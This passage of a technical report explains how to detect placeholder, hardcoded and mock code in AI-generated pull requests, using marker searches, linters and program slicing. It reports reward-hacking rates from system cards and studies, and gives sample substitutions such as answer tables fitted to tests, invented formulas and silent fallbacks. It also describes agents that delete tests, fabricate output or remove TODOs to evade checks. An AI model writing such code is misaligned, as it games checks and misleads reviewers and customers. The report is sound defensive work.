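# Detecting placeholder, hardcoded and mock code in AI-generated changes before merge

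## What substituted code looks like and where it can be caught

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on a software project with some independence. It reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and finishes with a written report of what it did. Most of what agents produce is ordinary code, good or bad. Sometimes, however, an agent writes a *substitution*, which is code that takes the place of the behaviour the user requested without implementing it. For example, the agent might write a function that returns a fixed number when the task called for a calculation, or a fake payment service when the task called for a real one.

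*Placeholder* and *stub* are narrower terms. A placeholder is code that stands in for logic nobody has written yet, whether or not a comment marks it as one. A stub is a function with the right name and inputs but an empty or trivial body, or one that returns a fixed answer. Either can compile, pass the project's tests and read well, so teams need checks designed specifically to detect them.

### The merge gate and its evidence

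Programmers keep the official version of a project on a main branch. An agent or a human programmer edits a copy, then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into that branch. Its main part is the diff, a line-by-line listing of what the change adds and removes. Opening a pull request usually starts continuous integration, a service that builds the changed project on a clean machine and runs its tests. People, and lately language models too, read the diff and either approve it or ask for more work. The merge gate is the full set of automatic and human checks that a change must pass before it joins the main branch.

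A gate can check the text of a change, its structure, its behaviour when run, and the agent's report. The text includes comments, variable names and error messages, which a tool can search in a fraction of a second without a working build. To check structure, a tool parses the code without running it and can find, for example, whether a function's result depends on its inputs, or whether production code imports a module from the test folder. Checking behaviour requires running the code, and somebody has to decide which inputs to try and what outputs to expect. The report takes the least effort to read, but it is weak evidence on its own because the same system wrote both the code and the report.

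Code can have the right structure but lack the required behaviour. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models written requirements and design diagrams for 61 Python repositories. The models were good at creating the modules the diagrams called for, but the best average test pass rate was 19.39%. The models are old by now (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were among them), so the number is no guide to current agents. But a gate that checked only whether the expected classes and functions exist would have passed a lot of code that did not work.

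Running the tests gets closer to what the user cares about, but tests are still "proxies for intent, never the intent itself", as *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team on training coding agents, puts it. They can pass an incorrect solution (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). The team builds training tasks from real pull requests and accepts a test script as valid if it fails on the old code and passes on the human fix. The team acknowledges that this does not guarantee that the tests match the instruction. The procedure also does not rule out substitutions, because a function with the expected answers hardcoded will also make the failing script pass.

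### One function, five substitutions

Suppose an online shop needs a function `shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode)`, which should request a price from a carrier's web service and return it. In its simplest correct form it is one line long:

```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    return CarrierClient().price(weight_kg, postcode)
```

`CarrierClient` sends the request over the network. The task comes with two tests, which check that sending 2 kg to postcode 10115 costs 7.90 euros and sending 12 kg to postcode 80331 costs 13.90. Live prices change and networks fail, so the tests replace `CarrierClient` with `FakeCarrierClient`, which returns recorded prices. Using a fake like this inside a test is good practice. It is a kind of *test double*, a stand-in for a real component during testing. Mocks and stubbed clients are other kinds.

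The recorded prices are the *oracle*, the reference for checking whether a test's output is correct. They cover only two parcels, and nobody knows the right price for a 7 kg parcel to Hamburg without asking the carrier.

The most candid substitution is the **marked stub**:

```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    # TODO: call the carrier's API
    return 7.90
```

Even a hurried reviewer has a fair chance of noticing the substitution, because the agent left a comment about the missing call. In a diff of forty files, the reviewer may still skip the comment or take it for a note about a later improvement. The function fails the 12 kg test, but it would pass if the suite contained only the 2 kg test, or only an agent-written test that required a positive price.

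Delete the comment and the behaviour stays exactly the same. This is the **bare constant**:

```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    return 7.90
```

The reviewer now sees a short line that could well be a flat rate. Many shops charge flat rates, so a reviewer who has not read the task closely has no reason to object. The remaining clue is that the function uses neither of its inputs.

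The **answer table** removes that clue as well:

```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    prices = {(2, "10115"): 7.90, (12, "80331"): 13.90}
    return prices.get((weight_kg, postcode), 9.90)
```

Both tests pass. The code looks like a small table of known rates with a reasonable default, and a hurried reviewer might assume that somebody will fill in the rest later. The giveaway is that the entries are exactly the tested inputs, which the reviewer will notice only by comparing the function with the test file.

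With the **invented formula**, even that comparison turns up nothing:

```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    island_fee = 4.00 if postcode in ISLAND_POSTCODES else 0.00
    return round(6.70 + 0.60 * weight_kg + island_fee, 2)
```

The tests pass again (6.70 + 0.60 × 2 is 7.90, and 6.70 + 0.60 × 12 is 13.90) because a straight line fits any two points. Heavier parcels cost more and islands cost extra, so to many readers this would look more careful than the correct one-liner. Every price it returns is plausible, but only the two in the tests reflect what the carrier charges. To catch this, the reviewer would have to ask where the 0.60 came from.

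Last comes the **silent fallback**:

```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    try:
        return CarrierClient().price(weight_kg, postcode)
    except Exception:
        return FakeCarrierClient().price(weight_kg, postcode)
```

The function visibly calls the carrier's service and does what the user wanted when the service answers, so in one respect it is a borderline case. It also looks like responsible error handling, but when the call fails, it discards the error, logs nothing, and gives the customer a made-up price that looks exactly like a real one. If the client has the wrong address or the production server lacks the carrier's password, this happens on every request.

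Users report this pattern in *Feedback on Claude’s tendency to produce fallback/mock implementations*, a thread on the forum of Replit, which sells a coding agent. One user describes catching the assistant adding fallbacks, such as generating a new identifier when no match exists "instead of just failing". Another still finds mock data and placeholders after explicitly asking for none. These are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

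### Bugs, loud stubs and the scoring of checks

A wrong price can come from an ordinary bug rather than substituted code, if the agent attempted the requested behaviour but got it wrong. For example, it might call the carrier but send the weight in grams when the service expects kilograms. Much of the failing code in the *RealBench* experiment also seems to contain ordinary bugs, since Li and colleagues attribute the modules' poor quality to grammar and logic errors.

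A developer can fix the grams mistake by changing one line, but replacing the invented formula means writing the carrier integration from scratch, possibly months after everyone else assumed it was finished. To tell the two apart, a reviewer needs the task description but doesn't have to judge what the agent intended. The diff alone doesn't show whether a bare constant is a substitute for the real calculation or a flat rate the shop wanted.

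A *loud stub* is different again:

```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    raise NotImplementedError("carrier call not written yet")
```

A loud stub is also missing the behaviour, but its first call raises an error, so an ordinary test of the price fails and no customer receives a false quote. Teams merge these stubs on purpose, to settle a function's name and inputs before anyone writes the body. The five substitutions are dangerous because they can return a well-formed price and let the program continue.

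A check for substitutions can miss real ones and flag legitimate code. *Recall* is the share of real substitutions that the check flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are real substitutions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pull requests contain a substitution, and a check flags 30 requests, 15 of them correctly. Its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its precision is 15/30, or 50%. A check that flagged all 1,000 would have 100% recall but only 2% precision, and reviewers would soon stop reading its warnings.

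### How often current models do this

AI developers test each major model's abilities and safety and publish the results in a document called a system card. They seldom report hardcoding separately and instead include it under *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score from a grader without doing the task.

In the most relevant of these tests, Anthropic gives a model impossible coding problems, so the model can pass each problem's tests only by cheating. Anthropic runs the problems with and without a prompt that tells the model not to hack.

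| Model | Hack rate, no added prompt | Hack rate, anti-hack prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The rates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Section 4a*, part of a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card. The rates for Opus 4.7 come from a report on that model's card by the technology site All Things How. *Reward Hacking*, another page of the third-party summary, adds that these problems were separate from the environments Anthropic trained the model in.

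These rates are high, but they come from a test that can't be passed honestly, and most real tasks can be. The figures also combine all kinds of cheating, so we can't tell how many of the hacks were hardcoded answers. Every value is a multiple of 2.5 points, which would fit a set of only 40 runs. If that guess is right, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three runs. The effect of the prompt on Opus 4.7 looks too large to dismiss as a result of the small sample. A plain instruction not to cheat seems worth including, even if the model still cheats in one attempt in eight.

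More recent cards cover training, in which a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports rewarded cheating in about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of agentic coding environments, against 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were far more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model on the environments they shared. The classifier flags episodes in which the model seeks answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. It would not count an answer table copied from tests that came with the task, so 0.06% is not a hardcoding rate. A separate classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes on shared environments for a final report that contradicted what the model had done.

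Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a broader review but gives no comparable rates. Another Claude model summarised about 1.5 million training episodes, various Claude models read some 400 transcripts in full, and a human examined the noteworthy claims. Recurring behaviours included fabricating the output of programs that had not run, inventing missing inputs without saying so, and editing or deleting tests to pass. External pilot users also complained that the model only partly carried out instructions.

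*The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen Team's automated review of how an internal Qwen-Turbo model behaved on its training tasks. The review flagged "visible-test overfitting", roughly fitting the code to the tests the agent can see, in 30.00% of runs. Tampering with the tests' expected results appeared in 3.69%. The team classes these as behaviours through which an agent *may* pass without solving the task, so 30% is closer to an upper limit on hardcoded answers than a count of them. Runs flagged for overfitting passed 51.62% of the time, against 59.99% for all runs, possibly because agents resort to it when a task is already going badly. The same paper reports that better task filtering and monitoring of the agent's actions cut the rate of hacked solutions from 28.57% to 0.56% across three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

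Rates also vary widely between developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan, an independent AI testing company, measured reward hacking across 25 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, had a rate of 62.8%, and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, had one of 50.9%. The rate was only 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both from Anthropic, and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The published results do not separate coding from other tasks, but a team that switches its agent from one vendor to another still should not assume that the old error rate carries over.

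These sources count training episodes, test scenarios and deliberately impossible problems, and those counts can't be converted into a rate of placeholders per merged pull request.

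## Comments and wording that admit unfinished code

The easiest way to find placeholder, hardcoded or mock code is to search for comments that admit to it. Human programmers wrote such comments long before coding agents existed, and researchers call them *self-admitted technical debt*. Technical debt is Cunningham's 1993 metaphor for a shortcut that saves time now but makes later work harder. Programmers usually admit the debt in code comments, but *Prevalence, Contents and Automatic Detection of KL-SATD* (2020) notes that they sometimes do so in commit messages.

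The term covers more than substituted code. Someone who writes "TODO: rename this variable" admits debt in code that works, while the TODO in the marked stub means that the carrier call doesn't exist. A search for debt comments finds both, so a reviewer has to sort them.

### How far four words get

*MAT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested a very simple detector that searches comments for the tags TODO, FIXME, XXX and HACK. It ignores capitalisation and matches tags joined to other words, as in "pleasefixme". The test used 37,056 comments from ten Java projects, and earlier researchers had labelled 2,812 of those comments as admitted debt. Averaged over the projects, precision was 0.888 and recall was 0.650.

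An older list of more than 60 words and phrases, including "ugly" and "at a loss", did much worse, with a recall of 0.070. For example, it contained "remove this code" but missed a comment about removing "this old implementation". A list of phrases that language models often use will probably have the same problem.

Recall also varied widely between projects. The four tags found 93% of the admissions in ArgoUML, a diagram editor, but only about 21% in the text editor JEdit, whose programmers rarely used them. *Identifying Self-Admitted Technical Debts with Jitterbug* (2020) therefore uses a pattern only for comments with words like "todo" and "fixme", which are easy to find and almost always concern debt. Machine learning was not accurate enough to find the rest alone, so Jitterbug uses a model only to guide human readers.

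All these recall figures are for comments, so they exclude substitutions without one, such as a bare constant. If half of an agent's substitutions carried a comment admitting the substitution and the search found 65% of those comments, it would detect about 33% of all the substitutions.

### Phrases typical of language models

Models use old tags such as TODO, but they also have their own stock phrases. "In a real implementation" and "simulate" tend to appear where a model has described the missing logic instead of writing it. A model writes "for now" when it postpones the work, and "replace this with your actual implementation" when it leaves the work to the user. "Rest of the code" and "omitted for brevity" make sense in a chat window, where a person can paste the new lines into the old file. If an agent writes such a line into the file itself, it may have deleted the code that the line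 refers to.

These phrases come from keyword lists that researchers and tool authors compiled from what they happened to notice. The lists don't measure how often current agents use each phrase.

Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, looked for code comments that mention both a language model and technical debt. They searched public Python and JavaScript code on GitHub from November 2022 to July 2025 for phrases such as "generated by ChatGPT" and found 6,540 comments after removing duplicates. Only 96 of these contained one of the four tags. Two annotators read all 96 and discarded 15, ten because nobody had used AI and five because there was no technical debt.

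| Type of debt | Comments (of 81) | What the author concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 33 | poor structure or a temporary workaround |
| Requirement | 17 | a feature or function is incomplete |
| Test | 17 | tests are missing or need work |
| Defect | 11 | the code has a known bug |
| Documentation | 3 | the documentation is missing or unreliable |

Requirement debt is the category closest to substitution. One of its 17 comments is in a function credited to Gemini whose body prints a reminder to implement it. Requirement debt made up 21% of the sample, compared with 14% in an older study of ordinary comments, and test debt made up 21%, compared with 2%. Al Mujahid and Imran call the comparison exploratory, which is appropriate for a sample of 81 comments. The sample is also an imperfect match for this report because it mostly records people's doubts about code they got from a model, and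 an agent that leaves a stub is unlikely to name itself in the comment.

### A marker search, step by step

Suppose an agent adds the marked stub to a project that already contains 400 TODO comments. A tool that reported all 401 would make the new one hard to find, so the search should cover only the lines added in the diff.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) also had to separate new issues from old ones in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, a study of 302,600 commits (saved changes) by AI coding assistants. They ran code checkers on each file before and after the commit, and counted an issue as new only if it had no counterpart in the old version and was on a changed line. Without matching issues between versions, inserting ten lines at the top of a file would make every old issue below them look new. A simple marker search can skip this matching, but it will report some old comments again when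 an agent moves or re-indents them.

Next the tool has to separate comments from everything else. Consider three harmless lines of Python:

```python
print("Loading...")
heading = "My TODO list"
prices: tuple[float, ...] = (7.90, 13.90)
```

A plain text search for "TODO" and "..." flags all three. It also flags `const copy = [...items];` in JavaScript, where the dots are the spread operator, which copies the elements of a list. In Python, it flags docstrings (the descriptive strings at the top of functions) that explain how a to-do list works.

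A lexer avoids these mistakes. It splits source code into labelled pieces such as names, numbers, strings and comments, and the search then looks only at the comments. Python comes with a lexer, so a basic version is short:

```python
import io, re, tokenize

MARKERS = re.compile(
    r"\b(todo|fixme|hack|xxx)\b|for now|in a real implementation"
    r"|simulat|rest of (the )?code", re.IGNORECASE)

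def marked_comments(source, added_lines):
    for token in tokenize.generate_tokens(io.StringIO(source).readline):
        if (token.type == tokenize.COMMENT
                and token.start[0] in added_lines
                and MARKERS.search(token.string)):
            yield token.start[0], token.string
```

The function reports only on added lines but reads the whole file, because a lexer given only the diff couldn't determine whether an added line sits inside a long string that began further up. A syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a program nest, can replace the lexer and also shows which function a comment belongs to.

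The short version still misses listed phrases that are split across comment lines. If an agent writes "In a real" on one comment line and "implementation, call the carrier" on the next, neither line matches. For this reason, *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (Islam, Opu and colleagues, 2025) joined consecutive comment lines before analysing them.

Test files contain many legitimate fakes, so most teams will want to exclude them from the main results. Liu and colleagues recognise test files by their paths and names, such as a folder called `test` or a name ending in `_test.py`. Islam and colleagues use the standard Java test folder and also look for annotations such as `@Test` to find test files stored elsewhere.

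Generated files need the same treatment. Islam and colleagues first found 1,024 debt comments, but 409 of them came from one project, OpenAPI Generator, which contained hundreds of automatically generated client samples with the same templated TODOs.

I would not drop test files completely, though, because a test whose body is "TODO: add assertions" is also a placeholder and can make an untested function look tested. Listing warnings for test files separately seems a reasonable compromise.

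Finally, the tool reports the file, line and matching text, and returns an exit code that the continuous integration service can use to block the merge. For the marked stub, a reviewer sees "TODO: call the carrier's API" and can tell within seconds what is missing.

A language model could check comments in place of a pattern search, but results so far are not encouraging, at least for comments in test code. Islam and colleagues compared seven existing detectors with open and proprietary models on a sample in which only 1.28% of comments admitted debt. The four-tag search did best among the existing tools, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.75. The GPT and Gemini models found nearly all the admissions but raised far too many false alarms. This is hard to avoid when admissions are so rare. A detector that caught every one and wrongly flagged just 5% of the other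 comments would produce almost four false alarms for each real admission.

In *Finding Plotholes in AI-Assisted Code*, a programmer describes a tool that uses Devstral, a model he runs at home, to look for unfinished code. On a project of 98 files, the tool reported 11 findings, including two logging functions that did seem to be placeholders. The only finding it rated as high severity was an "explicit TODO/FIXME", but the flagged text was the ordinary comment "Get dashboard data".

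### Three open-source linters

A linter is a program that checks source code against a list of rules without running it. Several small projects now offer linters for the leftovers of coding models. *NoEllipsis* uses a lexer and can restrict itself to the added lines of a diff. *antislop* combines text patterns with a syntax tree, and *sloplint* relies on syntax trees. Their documented rules differ more than one might expect:

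| Text in the code | NoEllipsis | antislop | sloplint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A TODO comment | flags "stub-like" ones | flags | no listed rule, ignores "TODO: optimize later" |
| "Rest of the code" | flags | not listed | flags |
| "For now" | not listed | flags outside the default profile | flags "good enough for now" |
| An empty or dummy function body | flags | flags | not listed |
| Placeholder wording in a docstring | deliberately ignores | not stated | not stated |

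Under these rules, sloplint would probably miss the marked stub, because the stub's TODO contains no apology or any of the other listed phrases. NoEllipsis might catch it, but the documentation doesn't define "stub-like", so a team would have to test it. None of the three tools lists "in a real implementation" or "simulate" among its examples. Antislop users can add their own patterns in a settings file.

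NoEllipsis also compares a new file with the one it replaces. By default, it reports an error if the new version is 40% smaller or lacks a function that the old one had. This helps with "rest of the code" comments, where the damage comes from the code the agent removed.

The docstring rule shows what precision costs. NoEllipsis follows the principle "prefer a miss over a false positive", and ignoring docstrings spares users many false alarms. But an agent can write the admission there as easily as in a comment:

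```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    """Placeholder: returns a fixed price until the carrier API is connected."""
    return 7.90
```

Under its documented rules, NoEllipsis would not flag this function, and neither would the short search above. A team could also search docstrings and report the hits as warnings.

These projects' accuracy claims come from their own authors. antislop is advertised as having "zero false positives" in its default profile, which flags TODO and FIXME comments. That is hard to believe, because the four tags in Guo and colleagues' experiment were wrong about one time in nine on the easier question of whether a comment admits any debt at all. NoEllipsis has regression tests for code it should leave alone, but they show only that the tool behaves as intended on examples its author chose. Many markers are harmless, so even a perfect comment detector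 would flag code that nobody needs to change.

### Deleting the comment

Among the five versions of `shipping_quote`, the search catches only the marked stub. The answer table, the invented formula and the silent fallback contain no comments. sloplint has rules against empty error handlers, but they don't apply to the silent fallback because its handler returns a price.

Deleting the TODO line turns the marked stub into a bare constant. The customer in Munich still gets the wrong price, but the search no longer finds anything. This makes it risky to let an agent rerun the search until it passes. An agent that sees "line 2: TODO comment" can clear the warning by implementing the call to the carrier or by removing line 2, which is much less work. Linters' suppression comments create the same risk. In NoEllipsis, `# noellipsis: ignore-file` turns off the checks for a whole file, and whoever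 writes the code can add that comment.

An honest TODO is useful to the reviewer, but if a gate simply penalizes it, people and agents will learn to leave it out. I don't know how often agents do this, and a plain instruction not to may help. Still, it seems safer to send each hit to a reviewer together with the agent's original version, and to treat any new suppression comment as a hit.

### Stubs without markers in the Décalage study

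*Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many unlabelled stubs a model can produce. The study tested four small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model): two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, plus OpenCoder and DeepCoder. Each model had to write C++ code to implement 166 sections of eleven public requirements documents. For each section, the model planned up to five functions and then wrote them one by one, explaining its reasoning before each. Every model did this once with a general prompt and once with a prompt that asked for secure, defensive code.

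This produced 5,145 functions, which a program sorted into five classes by their bodies:

| Class | Body of the function | Stub? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | missing, or contains no statement | yes |
| Output or trivial only | prints, returns a constant or only declares variables | yes |
| Placeholder | contains wording such as "in a real implementation", "simulate" or "TODO" | yes |
| Minimal | a few statements without branches or loops | no |
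| Logic | branches or loops, or at least three non-trivial statements | no |

Stubs made up 27.8% of the functions under the general prompt and 28.5% under the secure one. Most were empty, and these functions with no statements made up 18.2% of all functions. Trivial bodies and placeholders together made up roughly another 10%, so placeholders, the class defined by its wording, were at most about a third of the stubs. But the sorting program removed comments before it looked for statements, so some of the empty functions may have contained a comment that a marker search would have found.

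When prompted for secure code, OpenCoder left stubs in about half of its functions. The larger Qwen model left fewer empty bodies but more placeholders, and the share of placeholders rose from 4.8% to 9.9% with the secure prompt.

The text around a stub can be convincing. In one example, the smaller Qwen model had to write a function that validates a website's HTML. Its reasoning covered parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, with named libraries for both, but the function body contained only comments and `return true`. If someone removes the comments, only `return true` remains.

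Mahmud and colleagues sent compiler errors back to the models and asked again for functions that were missing or had no body. Over two rounds, the share of planned functions that were stubs or missing fell from 28.1% to 16.5% under the general prompt and from 29.3% to 18.0% under the secure prompt, for the two Qwen models and OpenCoder combined. DeepCoder barely improved. The researchers ran no tests, so we don't know how many of the new function bodies met the requirements.

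Two annotators checked the measure by hand on 100 functions, 20 from each class. The program had labelled 60 of them as stubs, while one annotator counted 43 and the other 57. Against their judgements, the program's precision was 0.65 and 0.82, and its recall 0.91 and 0.86. Recall is probably lower on the full set, because functions the program didn't label as stubs make up about 72% of that set but only 40% of the sample, and the annotators found four and eight stubs among those 40. The 28% is therefore a rough figure that could be too high or too low.

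It also shouldn't be applied to frontier models. These four models were small enough to run on a laptop, had one attempt at each function before the repair rounds, and worked from the requirements text without a design. Many of their files did not compile. A large model working in an existing project might leave far fewer empty function bodies.

The program would also misclassify some of the `shipping_quote` versions under its five classes. It would count the correct one-liner as minimal, and it would presumably count the silent fallback as logic because of its `try` and `except`. But it would class the bare constant as a stub with or without its comment, because it examines the function's statements.

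## Static analysis of functions whose outputs ignore their inputs

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find a statement like `return 7.90` whether or not a comment marks it as a placeholder. The simplest rules look for suspicious patterns in the syntax tree, and many teams already run some of them in their linters. Slower methods trace how values move through a program, so they can also determine whether the weight and the postcode affect the price at all.

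### Rules that match the syntax tree

The syntax tree of the bare-constant function has two parameters and a body with one return statement, whose only child is the number 7.90. A linter can match parts of this shape without tracing any values.

An empty function body is the easiest pattern to detect. In Python, an empty `shipping_quote` returns `None`, so the shop gets no price and the checkout probably crashes. DeepSource's *Function/method with an empty body* describes a Python rule that flags such functions unless they contain a comment or docstring. That exception makes sense for a style rule meant to avoid confusing readers, but in a merge gate, a comment like "TODO: call the carrier's API" would presumably silence the rule. A search for placeholder comments would still find it, so a team needs both checks.

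SonarQube, a code analyser, has a Java rule, S3400, for methods that always return the same constant. *False negative java:S3400*, a post by MarkLee131 on the forum of SonarQube's maker, compares two methods that both return the word "fixed". SonarQube flagged the one that returned it directly but missed the one that put it into a one-element list and took it out again. A Sonar employee confirmed that the rule looks for a single return statement containing a literal (a value written out in the code) and doesn't evaluate longer expressions. A Java method that returned only the constant 7.90 would therefore trigger S3400, but an agent that rounded 7.90 to two decimal places before returning it would avoid the rule, probably unintentionally.

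JetBrains' *Method always returns the same value* (2026) describes a similar inspection in IntelliJ IDEA, a Java editor. A batch run over the project reports any method that always returns the same constant. While a programmer is typing, the editor reports only methods that have more than one return statement and that no subclass can override. A stub that only returns a constant has one return statement, so the editor doesn't flag it. JetBrains also bundles the inspection with Qodana, its analyser for continuous integration, and a team worried about stubs would want to switch it on there.

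Another SonarQube rule covers methods with several return statements that all return the same value. According to SonarSource's *Methods returns should not be invariant*, this is "surely a bug" when it happens on every path. The rule would catch the change if an agent added `if weight_kg > 10: return 7.90` above the existing line to make the function appear to use the weight. The Java version is tagged "symbolic-execution", a technique in which the analyser interprets the program with symbols in place of unknown values and tries to follow every possible path (Horváth, Kovács and colleagues, 2024, *Implementing and Executing Static Analysis using LLVM and CodeChecker*).

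The Python version of this rule has raised at least one false alarm. In *Critical False Positive when returning > and >= in python*, momoney posted a function that returned `b > c` on one path and `b >= c` on the other, with both variables set to 1. The results are False and True, but the rule flagged the function as always returning the same value. A Sonar employee accepted this as a false positive.

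### Unused parameters and their exemptions

For the bare constant, an unused-parameter rule gives the most informative warning because it names the inputs the function ignores. Pylint's *unused-argument / W0613* and Astral's *unused-function-argument (ARG001)* document such rules for the Python linters Pylint and Ruff. Each rule should produce two warnings here, for `weight_kg` and `postcode`.

Most linters treat an unused parameter as clutter, but it can also be a symptom of missing code. *Useless parameter*, GitHub's documentation for a Java query in the analysis engine CodeQL, says that either the programmer can remove the parameter or the method isn't using a value that it should use. Python teams can't rely on CodeQL for this check, because GitHub lists Python quality queries for unused imports, local variables and global variables, but none for unused parameters.

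Linters exempt some functions from these rules, which matters a lot for detecting substitutions. The plugin on which Astral based its rule has an option to skip empty functions, according to PyPI's *flake8-unused-arguments*. Ruff now skips stubs too, according to NewReleases' *Release Notes*. Ruff's code on GitHub defines a stub, for a different rule, as a function whose body contains only `pass`, an ellipsis, docstrings or `NotImplementedError`. If ARG001 uses the same definition, a function containing `return 7.90` is not a stub and still triggers the warning. By default, RuboCop, a linter for Ruby, skips empty methods and methods that only raise a not-implemented error.

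Exempting loud stubs does little to weaken a merge gate, because those functions fail on their first call. An exemption in *Unused Method Parameter*, a Python rule from the security company Xygeni, is more worrying. The rule ignores class methods whose body reads no parameters, on the grounds that they are "almost always an interface stub or override". A function that takes parameters but only returns a constant would therefore be flagged if it were free-standing, but ignored if it were a method of a class such as `ShippingService`. Within that class, the rule would flag a method that used the weight but not the postcode, yet miss one that used neither.

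There are good reasons for exemptions like this. Horváth and colleagues point out that for a practical bug finder, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every error. Interfaces also force programmers to accept parameters they don't need. A merge gate can catch more by switching off the exemptions, and doing so only for newly added functions keeps the number of extra warnings small.

A leading underscore also silences most of these rules. Astral recommends one for parameters left unused on purpose, so an agent told to clear all warnings can rename `postcode` to `_postcode`. Calls that pass the postcode by name would then fail, but calls that pass it by position would still work. When a diff adds an underscore to a parameter that the task mentions, a reviewer should treat the change like a new suppression comment.

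Some newer tools check for these patterns specifically in AI-written code. PyPI's *AI-SLOP Detector* describes a tool that checks for 27 patterns, including `return_constant_stub` and `pass_placeholder`, and combines them with other measures into a score for each file. In its "hard" mode, the build fails when the score reaches 70 or when there are three critical patterns. By the published formula, one critical pattern in an otherwise perfect file adds only about 4 points, plus a separate penalty for the pattern itself. A single stub that returns a constant could easily pass in a file of many working functions, so a team would do better to act on individual findings than on the score.

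### What it means to ignore an input

Both the literal rule and the unused-parameter rule are easy to escape by accident. Here the agent has added some logging and split the constant into a sum:

```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    surcharge = 0.60 * weight_kg
    log.info("Quote for %s, surcharge %s", postcode, surcharge)
    total = 6.70 + 1.20
    return round(total, 2)
```

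The function reads both parameters and doesn't return a literal, but its result is still 7.90 euros for every parcel. To catch it, a check needs a definition based on whether the inputs affect the output, not on how the code is written.

A function *ignores* an input if changing that input alone never changes the function's result or its side effects. Side effects are everything a function does apart from returning a value, such as writing to a database or sending a request. Considering only the result, `shipping_quote` ignores the weight if, for all weights *w* and *w′* and every postcode *p*,

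quote(*w*, *p*) = quote(*w′*, *p*).

"Alone" means that anything else the function reads, including non-parameters such as the clock or the carrier's reply, must stay the same in both calls. Otherwise, a carrier price increase between the calls would make the output appear to depend on the weight.

Two calls with different prices can disprove the equation, but no number of tests can prove it for all weights. Static analysis sometimes can. Security researchers have long studied the same problem as *non-interference*, typically to prove that a program's confidential inputs cannot influence its public outputs. *Automated Abstraction Refinement for Information Flow Security in Embedded Systems* (Becker-Kupczok, Ernst and Herber, 2026) does this for the kind of software that runs in cars and pacemakers. The paper also applies non-interference to integrity, where the goal is to keep untrusted inputs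 from influencing trusted outputs.

*Dependency-Based Information Flow Analysis with Declassification in a Program Logic* (2015) proves that two definitions of non-interference are equivalent. The first requires that any two runs of a program that start with the same public values also end with the same public values, whatever the secrets are. The second lists the variables that each output depends on and requires that none of them be more secret than the output. A tool can therefore check a finite list of dependencies instead of comparing an unlimited number of runs.

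A proof of non-interference is the desired result when it shows that a password doesn't influence a public web page. When checking for substitutions, the same proof is a warning that something is missing, for example if it shows that a parcel's weight doesn't influence its price.

This reversal also changes which mistakes are likely. An analyser that can't rule out an influence normally treats it as present, which causes false alarms in security work. Becker-Kupczok and colleagues note that analyses that ignore timing classify every system with a shared bus (a common channel between components) as insecure. In a search for substitutions, a falsely reported influence makes a stub look like working code, so the check misses it. If the analyser accounts for every possible influence and still finds none, the function does ignore the input. The remaining false alarms are functions that ignore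 an input for a legitimate reason, such as one that returns a flat shipping rate.

### Slicing backwards from the price

The standard method for finding influences is *program slicing*. For `shipping_quote`, it works as follows:

1. The tool lists every place where the function sets a variable and every place where it reads one. It links each read to the assignments that could have supplied the value. These links are called *definition-use chains*.
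2. It adds a link from each condition to the statements that run or don't run because of it. This relationship is *control dependence*.
3. It combines both kinds of links into a *program dependence graph*, with the function's statements and inputs as nodes.
4. From each return statement and each side effect, it follows the links backwards and collects everything it reaches. The resulting set is the *backward slice*.
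5. It checks which parameters and external reads, such as files or network replies, are in the slice. If a parameter appears in none of the slices, the function ignores it.

Slicing works in more than one programming language. *HoRStify* (2023), a security analysis for programs that run on a blockchain, builds on a language-independent correctness proof by Wasserrab and colleagues. The choice of graph affects the size of the slice, and a larger slice contains more influences that may not be real. According to *Sliced Slices* (2014), program dependence graphs produce the smallest slices of all the methods based on data flow.

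The backward slice for the bare constant contains only the return statement and the number 7.90, while the slice for the correct one-liner contains the call to the carrier's client, both parameters and the carrier's reply.

In the version with logging, the slice from the return statement reaches only `total` and the constants 6.70 and 1.20, while the slice from the logging line contains both parameters. Strictly speaking, the function doesn't ignore its inputs, because a heavier parcel produces a different log entry. A useful tool would therefore report each output separately. "The returned price depends on no input" is a much better warning than a verdict on the whole function, which one line of logging could change.

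Slicing also handles the example that SonarQube missed. The word "fixed" passes through a list on its way to the return statement, but a backward slice finds only literals. The tool needs a description of the library's list functions showing that they read no other data, and good analysers include such descriptions for common library functions.

### Inputs that only choose between fixed answers

The answer table is harder. Written with conditions, it looks like this:

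```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    if weight_kg == 2 and postcode == "10115":
        return 7.90
    if weight_kg == 12 and postcode == "80331":
        return 13.90
    return 9.90
```

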